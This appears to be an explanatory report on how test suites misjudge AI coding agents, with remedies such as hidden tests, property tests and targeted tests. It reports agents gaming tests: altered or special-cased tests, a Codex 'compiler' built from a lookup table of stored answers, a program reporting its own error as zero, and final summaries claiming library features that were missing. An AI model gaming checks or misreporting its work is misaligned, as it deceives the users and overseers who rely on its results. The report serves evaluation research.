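*SWE-Proof* (2026) searched for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the issues according to the official tests, but only 58.2% if any such difference counts as a failure. Nearly a third of its accepted patches therefore behaved differently from the developers' fix, close to the 29.6% in the earlier audit, though here too some of the differences may be harmless.

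METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests. This isn't an error rate, because maintainers also judge style and design and can reject working code. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would have had.

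The record of a run can help a team decide which accepted patches to inspect. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,136 passing runs with other passing runs on the same issues. A run scores higher if the agent does the same work as the others and moves in order from reading to editing to testing, and lower if it repeats failed steps. The paper labels the lowest-scoring 10.7% "Lucky Passes". The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

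A messy run can still end in a correct patch, so these percentages do not measure false acceptance. Of the 122 lucky passes, 15 were valid but unusual solutions. The most worrying are the 41 (3.6% of all passing runs) in which the agent apparently made only part of the fix and the tests did not catch the omission. A program sorted the runs into these groups using their logs, so someone would still have to check the patches.

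### Whole programs built to visible tests

Most SWE-bench patches are small, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 complete programs, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might need all three in one query.

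Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's hidden score was 43 to 48 percentage points below its visible score, depending on how the harness chose which version to improve next. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although size alone did not reliably predict the gap in any particular run.

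Most of the gap came from ordinary coding faults, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking, a term that usually means scoring well in a way the test's designers did not intend. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. The agent had built each feature separately and never made them work together.

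Deliberate tricks were rare, but one was extreme. Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the harness selected the lookup version because it had the highest visible score. Selecting by visible score is usually sensible, but it can favour a trick over a real but unfinished solution.

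Tests can also leave out an entire kind of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues examined another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and which passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler handled over 97% of their hidden tests that combined features in valid programs, but it scored only 83.3% overall on the hidden tests, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard suite missed this fault because it contained only valid programs.

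### Altered and special-cased tests

Estimates of how often agents cheat, for instance by altering tests or writing code that works only for the test cases, range from under 1% of runs to about a third. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the rate rose from 0.6% to 13.9% after further reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues cite another, whose developers reported signs of cheating in 20% to 36% of runs by stronger models. The benchmarks use different tasks and definitions, so none of these figures is a rate for ordinary work.

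Asking an agent to look for cheating in its own work has had mixed results. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up code for graphics processors over 100 steps and counted the runs that improved a visible speed test without improving performance in realistic use. Without any review, 78.5% of runs did this. The share fell to 59.1% when the model reviewed its history after each new best score, and to 61.5% when it did so after a random 15% of steps. But reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not lower the share, which suggests that luck played some part.

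On ten problems in scheduling, packing and similar areas, reviewing after each new best score worsened the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The visible score still determined which version was kept, and the reviews only added advice to the next prompt.

### Correct work that fails

The screening for SWE-bench Verified, done with the help of 93 annotators, flagged 61.1% of 1,699 issues for unfair tests. *RoboBugBench* (2026) notes that this screening looked only for tests that reject valid patches, which helps explain why so many weak tests remained. OpenAI's audit of 138 difficult issues in February 2026 showed that unfair tests remained too.

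Models sometimes passed such tests by recalling the fix from their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 issues that should have been almost impossible. In one Django issue, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's reasoning included a note that Django might have added the parameter around version 4.1. An agent that follows the request can therefore fail an unfair test that another agent passes because it saw the developers' fix in training.

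OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing Pro as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

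The engineers were more likely than the agents to notice tests that let incomplete work through, selecting this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true total could be higher. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

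*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents revive old scientific software or rebuild industrial programs from public specifications. While building it, the researchers recorded 28 faults in their own grading programs. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

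Researchers are more likely to investigate a strong model's unexpected failure than a pass, so they probably had more chances to notice false rejections here. These numbers therefore don't show that false rejections are 12 times as common as false acceptances.

Comparing the work of different models exposed several of the faults in the tasks. Three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, because the reference used a scale factor missing from the specification. In another task, three models produced identical logs that were one step ahead of the reference. The reference program had a timing error, and earlier checks had missed it because the same program had generated the expected answers. Agreement between models is only a reason to investigate, though. In one geometry task, four attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, and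 the reference was right.

Other thresholds were impossible to meet. Liu and colleagues solved each case using the method the specification prescribed and measured the error. Four of their thresholds were stricter than that method could achieve, so an agent that followed the instructions perfectly would have failed.

Checks in other benchmarks have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) confirmed that the checks for 27 of 82 tasks in one benchmark either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one, even though all of them were deterministic programs. In another benchmark, which used a model judge for its 500 tasks, the judge gave different verdicts on identical input in 72 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase in 47. These figures count tasks with at least one confirmed fault, so they don't measure the share of verdicts that are wrong.

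### Remedies for weak tests

Preventing the agent from editing the tests is easy and blocks the most direct kind of tampering. But it would not have stopped the agents that left their libraries unused, which already could not read or edit the tests, or the lookup-table compiler, which would have worked just as well with locked test files.

Hidden tests caught the lookup table immediately. They are most useful for deciding whether to accept the work, because an agent that receives their results can start tailoring its work to them too. Even limited results can have this effect, since the agents that ported the table saw only test names and whether each test passed. A team can use visible tests for repair rounds and keep a separate hidden set for the final decision.

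Showing the agent more tests is a less reliable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the tests the agent could see, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and for several other programs it hardly changed. More visible tests seem to help when the agent can do the required work but has overlooked it.

None of these audits compared test suites with and without property tests, so the argument for property tests is based mostly on how they work. A table of stored answers won't pass tests that use thousands of newly generated programs. But the generator still has to cover the right cases. One that produced only valid programs would have missed the other compiler's failure to reject invalid ones.

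The evidence for tests aimed at the changed code is more direct. When run on 133 of the accepted SWE-bench patches, the method Wang and colleagues used exposed a difference from the developers' fix in 56. Two general-purpose test generators exposed none, largely because they often failed to produce any tests for these projects. Wang and colleagues' method needs a correct fix to compare against, which a team working on a new issue doesn't have.

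A team can also turn each confirmed mistake into a permanent test. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers used models from two families to look for accepted patches that were wrong and to confirm each error with an input that exposed it. They turned these inputs into new tests, but kept a test only if it was passed by the developers' fix and every patch the models had not judged wrong. This left 493 new tests for 143 tasks. The filter guards against tests that are too strict, though it depends on the models' judgments. Two of the researchers checked 15 patches that the models had judged wrong; one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

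The most direct remedy for an unused library is to test the library itself. Ma and colleagues wrote a small app around each library to score the runs in which agents had no tests. A harness could supply such an app from the start, so that the tests could reach a feature only through the library. The researchers did not try this as a remedy, and they had to adapt each app to the agent's design. If the app were written first, the request would need to specify the library's interface precisely. Another option, similar to mutation testing, is to disable the requested code and confirm that tests fail.

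The same principle applies to numbers that a program reports about itself. In one task from Liu and colleagues, agents had to build a fluid simulator. A 134-line program with no simulation in it could get full marks by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting its own error as zero, because the check used the reported error without verifying it. In a chip layout task, the check recalculated the total wire length from the submitted layout, so a false report would have failed.

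A reviewer who reads the request can look for problems that no test covers. The run that produced no library would have been easy to catch this way. An unused library is harder to spot because all the expected files are there. The reviewer would have to read the code and not just the agent's summary, since all three GPT-5.5 runs without the warning ended with a message describing library features that were in fact unused or missing. Nobody has tested reviewers on these runs.

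Evidence on model reviewers is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite one benchmark in which model judges detected cheating better than hidden tests did, and another in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of cases.

Any of these remedies can add false rejections, so a team should try a new check on work it knows to be right as well as work it knows to be wrong. *Veritas* describes doing this for an agent that audits other checks. The researchers gave the agent one check written to be correct and another with a planted fault.
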